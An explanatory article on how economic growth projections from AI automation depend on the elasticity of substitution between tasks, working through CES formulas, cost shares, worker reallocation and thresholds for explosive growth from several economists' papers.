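# How AI growth projections depend on the assumed substitutability of tasks

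## Tasks, substitution and what counts as explosive growth

Economists use growth models to describe how labour, machines and technology combine to produce an economy's output, and how fast that output can rise. Several have added advanced AI to these models to study what happens to growth if machines take over much of the work that people do. They usually compare the results with growth in the richest economies, where income per head has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Some of the AI forecasts stay close to that rate for decades, while others far exceed it.

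A single model can produce very different growth projections. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (draft, March 2026), Jones and Tonetti run one model of the US economy with two settings. In one, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential work. Both runs use the same ease of substitution between tasks, but they differ in how much faster machines improve than people do (3.6 percentage points a year in the slow run, 9.5 in the fast one) and, with that, in the pace of automation. Other economists get a similar range by changing the ease of substitution. Growth projections therefore depend on how well plentiful output from automated tasks can substitute for scarce output from the rest, and on what share of tasks machines take over and how fast.

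### Production as a set of tasks

A task is a unit of work needed for production, such as tilling a field or reviewing a contract. The economist Joseph Zeira built a growth model on this idea in 1998, and most models of AI and growth build on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that each unit of a task takes one unit of labour until the task is automated. After that, one unit of capital (machines, computers, buildings) can replace the labour.

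In Jones and Tonetti's more realistic model, workers and machines each have their own productivity at each task, and a firm assigns the task to whichever costs less per unit of work. A task can therefore be automated because machines improve or because wages rise. The list of tasks stays fixed while the methods change. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

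In task-based growth models, substitution can happen within a task or between tasks. Within a task, machines and people are usually perfect substitutes, since a field tilled by a machine is as useful as one tilled by hand. Different tasks may be very poor substitutes for each other, because more tilling can't make up for a harvest that nobody gathers. An AI system that fully replaces a lawyer at reviewing contracts is evidence of substitution within a task, but it provides almost no evidence about substitution between tasks, which the growth forecasts depend on.

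### The CES production function

To add tasks up into total output, the models use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output. Each X is the amount of one task done by people or machines, and each a is a weight for how much that task matters. Here the weights add up to one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ (sigma). The substitution parameter ρ (rho) expresses σ in a form that is easier to use in an equation, and is negative when σ is below one.

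Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain the elasticity of substitution, σ, in terms of buyers' choices. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, purchases of it rise by σ% relative to the other. When σ is below one, the extra purchases do not make up for the lower price, so the cheaper good takes a smaller share of spending. For example, people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods have a σ above one, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful. At σ = 0, buyers do not substitute one good for the other at all, as with left and right shoes.

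A small example shows how much output depends on σ. Suppose an economy has two tasks of equal weight, each starting at an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. Machines then take over the first task and raise its output tenfold, while people still produce 1 unit of the second. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the machines' task contributes 0.5 × 10⁻¹ = 0.05 to the sum and the human task contributes 0.5. Raising the sum, 0.55, to the power −1 gives a total output of about 1.82, an increase of 82%.

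| σ | ρ | Output if the machines' task rises 10-fold | Output if it rises 100-fold | Ceiling on output | Machines' task as a share of spending after the 10-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none | 76% |

The ceilings arise because ρ is negative. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so as the machines' task becomes abundant, its term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the total comes to depend only on the human task. Economists call tasks with σ below one complements, and the slow ones bottlenecks or weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix algebra, where computers invert matrices very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

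At σ = 1 the formula is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, which here is the square root of the product X₁X₂. Each further tenfold rise in the machines' task then multiplies output by 3.16, however many times this is repeated. At σ = 2 the human task is no longer essential. If people did none of it, ten units of the machines' task would still yield an output of 2.5.

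The ceiling also rises steeply as σ approaches one. It is 8 at σ = 0.75 and 512 at σ = 0.9, so estimates of σ that look close can imply very different ceilings. The example assumes that displaced workers stay idle. In a real economy, many of them would move to the second task, and the gain would be larger than the table shows.

### Automated share, cost share and machine productivity

"AI will automate half the economy" could mean at least two things. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines perform. The cost share, s, is the fraction of total spending that goes to those tasks. Aghion and his co-authors derive the link between them for a simple case in which all tasks have equal weight and capital and labour spread evenly over their tasks:

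s/(1 − s) = (f/(1 − f))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, machines do 80% of tasks, and there are 32 units of capital (K) for each unit of labour (L). Each automated task then produces eight times as much as each human task, but each unit of its output sells for 1/64 of the price. As a result, automated tasks receive only a third of total spending.

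Adding capital lowers the machines' one-third share of costs, while automating more tasks raises it. If capital doubles and nothing else changes, the share falls to a fifth because the machines' output becomes even cheaper. If machines then take over half of the remaining human tasks, it rises to 56%. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race between the two effects, and in one of their simulations the share of tasks that are automated approaches 100% while those tasks' share of costs settles at about one third.

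Something like this race may already have happened. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use for US private business, the automated share of tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rises from 35% to 42%. The income figures come from official accounts. The task figures are much less reliable, because Jones and Tonetti got them by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call the measurement "heroic" themselves.

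*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at the AI company Anthropic, separates how productive machines are at the tasks they perform from how many tasks they can help with and how often firms use them. In its middle scenario for 2030, AI can help with 30% of the economy's tasks. Firms use it 40% of the time when those tasks come up, or in 12% of all work, and it cuts the cost of that work by roughly 36%. Since labour accounts for 60% of income, overall productivity rises by about 3%.

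Their "30% of tasks" also shouldn't be compared directly with Jones and Tonetti's 81%. Korinek and colleagues weight each task by its share of the wage bill before AI, so a well-paid task counts for more than a badly paid one. Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

### Two meanings of explosive growth

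In one sense, explosive growth means growth above a certain rate. Davidson sets the threshold at more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times the present rate, and an economy growing that fast doubles in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use nearly the same threshold but require output to exceed 130% of its highest previous level, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

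In the other, mathematical sense, explosive growth means that output reaches infinity in finite time. Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type II growth explosion. In their milder Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date.

Output can become infinite at a definite date if the growth rate rises with output. If an economy starts at 2% growth a year and its growth rate doubles every time its output doubles, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years. Growth looks ordinary for most of that time and passes 30% a year only three or four years before the end.

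Trammell and Korinek point out that no real economy can produce infinite output. They read such results as describing a path an economy might follow until it runs short of something like land or energy.

An economy that grew at a steady 35% a year forever would be explosive by Davidson's threshold, but its income would never become infinite. In the fast run of Jones and Tonetti's March draft, growth is still just under 10% in 2040, well short of that threshold, yet income becomes infinite within the following two decades. The most extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues' paper has US growth at 15% a year in 2030, which is extraordinary but meets neither definition.

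Some arguments that sound like disputes over whether growth will explode are about rates between ordinary and explosive growth. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor objects that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of only 13% by 2040 and expects at least 30%. The meaning of "explosive" also varies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean superexponential, which covers any path on which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

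### Why replacing people with machines can speed up growth

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more people. Extra machines raise output, and some of that output pays for more machines. Today, with a fixed number of workers to run them, each new machine adds less than the last, so the growth from this reinvestment slows. If machines can do the workers' part as well, that growth no longer has to slow. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through the extreme case, in which machines substitute perfectly for people. Growth then depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year and how much of the output people reinvest. If that building rate stays constant, output grows exponentially even without new technology. If technology keeps raising the rate, growth accelerates.

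Davidson argues that people once drove a similar feedback loop. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up over the millennia. The loop ended around 1880, when families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they got richer. AI that could replace human workers might restore it. Whether AI must replace them at every task or only at enough tasks depends largely on σ.

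### Diminishing returns to research

New ideas do not arrive at a constant price. Diminishing returns to research means that each successive 1% improvement in technology takes more research effort than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu write it this way:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is research effort, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up technological progress, and φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The long-run outcome depends on the ratio λ/φ. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for the US economy from earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. At that value, keeping technology growing at 1% a year requires research effort to grow by about 3% a year, doubling about every 22 years.

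Rich countries have roughly managed this by training more and more researchers, and economic growth has held steady for the last 80 years. If slower population growth slows the supply of new researchers, models of this kind predict that economic growth will slow too, and Davidson considers stagnation as plausible as an explosion. AI could change the outlook by letting research effort grow with output.

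Estimates of how much it would change differ, even between two papers that Anton Korinek co-wrote. In his scenarios paper with Charles Jones, even the extreme case leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6% higher in 2030 than without AI, because ideas build up slowly and better ideas do not lead to further automation in that model. His paper with Davidson and colleagues includes that feedback. In its simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, produces infinite output within six years.

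## How much output rises when part of the work is automated

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at some tasks overnight, and nothing else in the economy changed. If σ is below one, output would jump to a new level and stop there. Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the size of the jump. The formula leaves out a lot, including growth over time, but it isolates the effects of σ and the amount of work machines take over.

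### Deriving the formula

Sort all tasks into two groups: those that machines take over (M) and the rest (R). The CES function then has two terms:

Y^ρ = a_M X_M^ρ + a_R X_R^ρ

The derivation starts with spending. In a competitive market, the price of a task equals the value that one more unit of it adds to output. Multiplying that price by the quantity gives total spending on the group, and the group's cost share turns out to be its term divided by the whole sum:

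s = a_M X_M^ρ / Y^ρ

So if a third of all spending goes to group M, its term makes up a third of the sum.

As the machines' output, X_M, goes to infinity, the group's term shrinks to zero because ρ is negative. The other tasks are unaffected, so their term stays the same, and the sum falls to a fraction 1 − s of its original value.

To get back from the sum to output, raise it to the power 1/ρ. Output therefore changes by a factor of (1 − s)^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), this is the same as:

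new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The earlier example with two equal tasks is the special case where s is one half. At σ = 0.5 the formula then gives 2, the ceiling shown in the table.

The s in the formula is the cost share before automation, which economists can often estimate from national accounts. Jones and Tonetti point out that earlier versions of the result instead used the fraction of tasks, which is much harder to observe.

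| Cost share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In the top row, the gain in output ranges from 0.7% to 6%, depending on σ. In the bottom row, the resulting economy ranges from less than three times today's size to 8,000 times.

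This happens because σ determines the exponent, which is 1/3 at σ = 0.25 and 3, nine times as large, at σ = 0.75. Each figure in the right-hand column is therefore the left-hand figure raised to the ninth power. Raising 1.007 to the ninth power barely changes it, but raising 2.7 to the ninth power gives roughly 8,000. Two economists who disagree about σ can thus agree closely about the effects of automating a small industry, while their estimates for automating nearly everything differ by a factor of thousands.

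Automating the last few per cent of the work also raises output more when σ is high. Each time machines take over half of the remaining work, measured by its original cost share, output is multiplied by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This factor is 1.26 at σ = 0.25, 2 at σ = 0.5 and 8 at σ = 0.75.

### Software and all cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for around 2% of US GDP. For a share that small, the proportional gain in output is approximately the cost share multiplied by σ/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5 the multiplier is one, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%, roughly a year's normal growth. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, the gain is 0.9%.

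Jones and Tonetti's more speculative case covers everything a remote worker could do with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so the cost share is one third. With σ = 0.3, they report a gain of 18% (exact arithmetic gives 19%). Infinite productivity in a third of the economy therefore raises output by less than nine years of 2% growth would. They remark that the number seems small, and explain that the other two thirds of the economy limit output.

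The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes a version of the same passage that uses σ = 0.5 and gets a 50% increase. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones's essay also calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, assumed to be 50% of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives that number at σ = 0.2, while at σ = 0.5 output would double. A cost share of one third with σ = 0.3 also gives 19%, so quoting the number alone hides both the cost share and the σ behind it.

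These results describe a single jump in the level of output with everything else held fixed, so they are not forecasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives two reasons to expect productivity in the remaining tasks to change as well. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas Coey expects strong incentives to aim research at the bottleneck tasks. Better machines might also make people more productive at those tasks if people and AI do them together. The model rules this out by assuming that, within a task, machines can only replace people.

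Either effect could raise output a lot, because once the automated tasks are infinitely abundant, total output is proportional to the output of the remaining ones. If people got 19% better at those, output would rise by another 19%, as much as the infinite automation of all cognitive work had added. Coey doesn't model either effect and so gives no estimate of its size.

### When displaced workers move to other tasks

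Like the two-task example, the formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they move to other tasks instead, they add to output that is still scarce.

The effect is simplest to see when all tasks have equal weight, people do all of them at the start, and each task has the same number of equally productive workers. The automated share f and the cost share s are then the same number. If machines take over a fraction f of tasks, the whole workforce can crowd into the remaining 1 − f, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as many workers as before. Its output rises by that factor. Since the automated tasks no longer limit anything, total output rises by the same factor again:

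gain with reallocation = (1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − f) = (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use this last expression in their account of past growth to measure how automation makes labour more productive by concentrating it on fewer tasks. They leave the extra factor out of their calculations for software and cognitive work.

If ρ = −0.5, then σ = 2/3 and the exponent is 2. Suppose machines take over a third of all tasks. If the displaced workers stay idle, output rises to 1.5² = 2.25 times its old level. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1.5 times as many workers, and output rises to 1.5³, or about 3.4 times its old level.

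Reallocating workers makes a very large difference when little human work is left. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which 5% of tasks can never be automated. Their examples include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. By their formula, infinitely automating the other 95% would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3, if no workers were reallocated. If the entire workforce moved into the last 5% of tasks, each task would have 20 times as many workers and output would rise about 72-fold. At 2% growth a year, an economy takes 65 years to grow 3.6-fold and about 216 years to grow 72-fold.

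Reallocating workers raises output even when tasks cannot substitute for each other at all (σ = 0). The exponent in the original formula is then zero, so infinite productivity at a third of the tasks adds nothing to output if the displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, output rises by half, entirely because more people are doing the work that machines can't.

These figures are the most that reallocation could add, because they assume that people do all the remaining work and that anyone can do any of it. In the cognitive-work example, a third of GDP goes to capital, and moving office workers into other jobs doesn't add any capital. If cognitive workers are half of the workforce and all of them move into the other jobs, the number of people in those jobs doubles while the capital stays fixed. At σ = 0.3, the gain is then about 48%, compared with 19% if the displaced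 workers stay idle and 78% under the equal-task formula.

Some remaining bottlenecks may be physical resources rather than labour. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to look more like energy limits than shortages of human labour. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources. An economy short of electricity or land gains much less from additional workers.

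The rise in output also depends on whether people can switch to other kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues give the example of a software engineer, who may struggle to become an electrician. In their most extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030 while people search for new kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI lets users of its growth model choose between free movement of workers and none at all. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes free movement, the default, as relatively aggressive and no movement as extremely conservative. With 95% of tasks automated, this setting alone can change projected output by a factor of up to 20, as much as raising σ from 0.3 to about 0.6 would in the formula without reallocation.

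### At and above σ = 1

As σ approaches one, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit, and so does the gain. At σ = 1, the gain is infinite for any cost share above zero, so infinitely productive software would make the economy's output infinite even though software is only 2% of the economy. The gain is also infinite when σ is above one, because the machines' term in the sum grows instead of vanishing.

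Jones and Tonetti regard this as a reason to think that σ is below one, because it seems absurd that perfecting a single task could end all scarcity. The argument has some merit, but it depends heavily on the assumption that productivity in that task becomes infinite. At σ = 1, output rises in proportion to machine productivity raised to the power s. A tenfold improvement in software, which has a 2% share, would therefore raise output by less than 5%, which is not an absurd result.

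The same arithmetic helps interpret Jones's comparison: a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its users are plainly not 100 million times more productive. If the improved tasks had a cost share of 2% at the start, a 100-million-fold improvement would raise total output by about 45% at σ = 1 and by 2% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2 it would raise output about 40,000-fold, which clearly didn't happen. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against a σ of 2 for computing, but by itself it can't distinguish a σ of 1 from a σ of 0.5.

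### A tenfold improvement instead of an infinite one

No machine is infinitely productive, so this table shows how much of the gain remains if the automated tasks produce only ten times as much as before. Their term in the sum then shrinks to s × 10^ρ instead of disappearing, and output rises by a factor of ((1 − s) + s × 10^ρ)^(1/ρ). The table again assumes that displaced workers stay idle, but it can now include σ = 1, where output rises by a factor of 10^s.

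| Cost share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.05 times |
| One third | 1.14 times | 1.43 times | 1.80 times | 2.15 times |
| 95% | 2.7 times | 6.9 times | 8.5 times | 8.9 times |

At σ = 0.25, a tenfold productivity improvement raises output almost as much as an infinite one. Tasks are such poor substitutes that further progress on the same tasks adds almost nothing to output. Jones and Tonetti's 18% figure for cognitive work is therefore fairly robust to the assumption of infinite productivity, because a tenfold improvement gives almost exactly the same result at σ = 0.3.

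At σ = 0.75, the gain from automating 95% of the economy falls from 8,000-fold to 8.5-fold if the machines are only ten times as productive as the workers they replace. Making part of the economy ten times as productive can't raise total output more than tenfold if nothing else changes. Even a 4,000-fold gain would require machines about 390,000 times as productive as the workers they replaced. The enormous numbers in the corner of the first grid therefore depend on enormous improvements in the machines as well as on σ.

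Reallocation makes the machines' productivity more important, even when σ is low. The next table repeats the two equal-task cases for machines that produce either an infinite amount or ten times what people used to produce.

| Case | Machines | Displaced workers idle | All displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third automated, σ = 2/3 | Infinite | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| One third automated, σ = 2/3 | Tenfold | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
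| 95% automated, σ = 0.3 | Infinite | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 95% automated, σ = 0.3 | Tenfold | 3.5 times | 10 times |

When 95% of tasks are automated and the displaced workers stay idle, output is almost the same whether machines are ten times or infinitely more productive. If the workers move to the remaining tasks, infinitely productive machines multiply output by 72, but machines that are ten times more productive multiply it by only about 10. With the less productive machines, the remaining tasks have 20 times as many workers as before while the automated tasks produce only ten times as much, so the automated tasks are the bottleneck.

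Forecasts for the next few years typically involve much smaller changes than these. In the middle scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, the work that AI makes cheaper accounts for only about 7% of total spending. Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation that doesn't depend on σ, multiplies this share by the size of the cost cut. The resulting productivity gain is 3.2%, compared with 2.9% from the exact calculation at σ = 0.5 (both measured in logarithms). Repeating the exact calculation gives 2.6% at σ = 0 and 3.2% at σ = 1. If AI instead made the same 7% of work completely free, and workers and capital could move to other tasks, the gain would range from about 8% at σ = 0 to infinity at σ = 1.

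## When partial automation makes growth accelerate without limit

If σ is below one, a single wave of automation, however large, raises output only once. Aghion and colleagues found that if the waves continue, growth can stay constant for centuries as long as some tasks are still not automated, but can explode if every task is eventually automated.

### Steady growth from endless automation

If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the automated share, f, rises towards 100% but never reaches it. After a century, people still do 37% of the tasks they started with, and after five centuries they do 0.7%.

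As workers crowd into the remaining tasks, a fixed workforce L has the effect of a larger one, by the same arithmetic as for a single wave:

effective labour = L × (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so effective labour quadruples each time the share of tasks not yet automated halves. Because that share shrinks by a constant percentage each year, effective labour also grows by a constant percentage. Its growth rate is the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year divided by 1 − σ. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives 2% growth at σ = 0.5 and 1.4% at σ = 0.3.

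Output can grow as fast as effective labour only if capital does too. Automation spreads capital over more tasks, leaving less for each, but this effect fades as f approaches one because few tasks remain to be automated. With a constant investment rate, capital and output both eventually grow as fast as effective labour. In this case, the automated tasks' share of costs settles at about one third.

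This result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, growth usually doesn't stabilize. In another of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, general technology improves by 2% a year while automation proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share of income constant. Output growth then equals technology growth plus f times the growth of capital. When half of all tasks are automated (f = 0.5) and capital grows about as fast as output, output grows roughly 4% a year. Growth keeps rising while f rises, and it falls back once automation stops.

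Automation can also outpace investment in machines. If there is less capital per automated task than labour per human task, output rises when some people go back to tasks that machines could do. Trammell and Korinek describe workers and machines in this situation as perfect substitutes at the margin. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can build machines, and automating more tasks doesn't help until more machines have been built.

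### What full automation changes

Once machines can do every task in the production of goods, output is proportional to the capital stock, and its growth rate is:

growth = technology growth + investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Better technology raises output per unit of capital, so the growth rate itself keeps rising, which makes this a Type I explosion.

The acceleration can be slow. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year and produces 0.4 units of output a year per unit of capital. If technology improves by 2% a year, growth starts at 5% and takes about 70 years to reach 30%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that removing people from production doesn't by itself bring explosive growth in Davidson's sense soon.

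Automating research can have a stronger effect. Suppose people still make the goods, but machines do all the research. Better technology raises output, which buys more machines, which do more research. Research effort, I, now grows in line with technology, A, and the equation for new ideas becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − φ)

If λ/φ is above one, the growth rate rises with the level of technology and income becomes infinite in finite time. If it is below one, the extra machines can't keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Using an estimated ratio of about one third for the US economy, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would raise long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, but would not make growth explosive.

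AI might change λ/φ. Aghion and colleagues note that a machine may be able to absorb much more existing knowledge than a human researcher, which would remove one reason ideas get harder to find. But if good ideas are running out, machines will also find it harder to come up with new ones.

They also argue that some essential tasks may remain hard to improve even after machines take them over. Computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. An economy could still have such bottlenecks even if machines did every task.

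### Partial automation at σ = 1

In Aghion and colleagues' model, infinite income requires full automation when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, because the tasks people still do cap output. When σ = 1, those tasks no longer cap output, so partial automation can be enough.

Two feedbacks then reinforce each other. Better technology raises output and therefore investment in machines, and more machines in research produce better technology. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, describes their combined strength as a loop gain. If technology raises output one for one, it can be written as:

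loop gain = (λ/φ) × f_research / (1 − f_goods)

Each f is the share of tasks that machines do in that activity. If the loop gain is above one, each round of feedback is larger than the last and income becomes infinite in finite time, but if it is below one, the rounds shrink toward zero.

If λ/φ is 0.32 and the automated share is the same in both activities, the loop gain passes one when machines do about 76% of all tasks, including those they already do. Growth can therefore explode while people still do about a quarter of the tasks.

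The published proof of this result contained a mistake, but the condition still holds. Philip Trammell found and fixed the mistake, and Jones later posted a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced when he gave it the problem.

### A threshold of 13%

Davidson and colleagues get explosive growth from far less automation in a model with separate research sectors, some of which improve AI itself. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that at σ = 1 the condition for explosive growth depends only on today's labour share, the returns to research in each sector and the share of tasks automated in each.

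Their feedbacks all run through the supply of AI labour, meaning the amount of work that AI systems can do. It depends on how many chips the economy has bought, how good the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks that people used to do in some sector, the labour input there rises by f%. The effects on the future supply of AI labour then add up as follows:

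- **Software research:** software improves by f_software × the returns to software research.
- **Hardware research:** chips improve by f_hardware × the returns to hardware research.
- **General research:** better technology raises output by f_general × the returns to general research, divided by the labour share because higher output also pays for more ordinary capital. The extra output buys more chips.
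- **Goods and services:** output rises by f_goods once ordinary capital has caught up, and this also buys more chips.

Growth is explosive if the total exceeds one. Davidson and colleagues take their research returns, the ratio λ/φ for each sector, from earlier estimates by Nicholas Bloom, Anson Ho and their respective co-authors. Rounded values of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, with a labour share of 60%, reproduce the thresholds they report:

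| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of the weights | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 + 5 = 6 | 17% |
| All sectors | 1 + 5 + 0.53 + 1 = 7.53 | 13% |

Growth speeds up a lot before the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate.

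The threshold is this low mostly because of hardware. Without the hardware and software terms, it would be 65% of the tasks that people do today instead of 13%. The hardware figure reflects decades in which chips improved very fast while the number of people working on them grew only a fifth as quickly. Trammell and Korinek point out that this implies returns of 5 only if progress in other fields contributed nothing to chips. That seems doubtful, since the chip industry draws on optics, chemistry and materials science. If the true figure were 2.5, the threshold would be 20% across all sectors and 40% for hardware research alone. Both thresholds are still low, so the result doesn't depend on the exact figure for hardware, though it does depend on σ = 1.

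The same sum helps explain the paper's simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years. Full automation of software research contributes 1, which puts the economy at the threshold, and the 5% automation elsewhere adds about 0.33. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI progress. They take the automated shares as given, so the six years don't include the time needed to reach those shares. They also leave out bottlenecks between tasks. According to the column, an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to explode.

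### Why a fixed automated share stops working below σ = 1

At σ = 1, a 1% rise in AI labour raises effective labour by f%, no matter how much AI labour there already is. In general, the percentage rise equals the automated tasks' cost share, s, which is their share of spending on all the tasks that people once did. At σ = 1, s always equals f. When σ is below 1, abundant AI labour gets so cheap that s falls towards zero, which weakens the feedback. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening".

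The dampening sets in quickly. Suppose AI does 20% of tasks in every sector and those tasks receive 20% of spending, which puts the economy comfortably above the 13% threshold. If AI then takes over no further tasks, the loop drops below the threshold once AI labour per worker has risen by:

- 23% at σ = 0.3
- 63% at σ = 0.5
- about 83-fold at σ = 0.9

At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in AI labour would reduce the automated tasks' share of spending to about 0.25% and the loop gain to about 0.02. Automating a larger fixed share of tasks would delay these declines, but no fixed share below 100% would prevent them.

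So the 13% figure can't be treated as a forecast of when growth will explode, and Davidson and colleagues don't present it as one. They consider bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI. The σ = 1 thresholds might be a decent guide to the early years of an acceleration if σ is 0.9, but they are a poor guide almost from the start if σ is 0.5.

### How fast automation would have to go

Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth can survive bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The condition follows from Aghion and colleagues' link between automated share and cost share. With AI labour in place of capital, it can be rearranged as:

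s/(1 − s) = [f/(1 − f) × (AI labour per worker)^−(1 − σ)]^(1/σ)

s holds steady only if the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, (1 − f)/f, falls at least (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labour per worker grows. The steady value of s must also be high enough to keep the loop above its threshold.

If AI labour per worker grows 2.7-fold a year, its natural logarithm rises by one each year. At that rate, AI labour per worker grows a thousandfold in about seven years and a millionfold in about fourteen. The table starts with 20% of tasks automated and shows what it takes to keep the automated tasks' share of spending from falling.

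| σ | The ratio (1 − f)/f must halve every | Automated share needed after a thousandfold rise in AI labour | After a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 years | 97% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 89% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 7 years | 33% | 50% |

At σ = 0.9, the required automation looks achievable. At 0.5 or below, AI would have to go from performing a fifth of all tasks to nearly all of them within seven years, and then keep halving the share not yet automated.

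For comparison, the automated shares that Jones and Tonetti use for US private business imply that the same ratio halved about every 23 years between 1950 and 2023. Their task data are rough, but even a large error wouldn't close a gap this large. At that historical pace and with σ = 0.5, the automated tasks' share of spending would start to fall if AI labour per worker grew faster than about 6% a year.

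AI may bring a faster pace, partly because the progress that multiplies AI labour also makes AI able to do more kinds of work. The two sides of the condition therefore aren't independent. Bottlenecks also encourage automation, because the reward for automating the remaining human tasks grows as they take up more of total spending. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do a task, however expensive they are to use, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to use them.

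The rescue condition gets harder to meet as growth accelerates, because AI labour then grows faster and the ratio has to halve in less and less time. On a path to infinite output, AI labour becomes infinite at a definite date, so the share of tasks left to people has to reach zero by that date, not just eventually. For σ below one, then, the condition describes how quickly the economy must approach full automation rather than an explosion under partial automation. Jones and Tonetti's fast run likewise explodes only when machines take over the last human tasks.

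A few tasks that AI never takes over are therefore enough to rule out infinite output. If 5% of tasks always need people, the ratio can't fall below 0.05/0.95. Starting from 20% automation, with AI labour still growing 2.7-fold a year, the condition can hold for at most about 6 years at σ = 0.3, 9 years at σ = 0.5 and 43 years at σ = 0.9. Reducing the permanent human share from 5% to 1% extends the limit surprisingly little at the two lower values of σ, to about 9 and 12 years. At σ = 0.9, it rises to 60 years.

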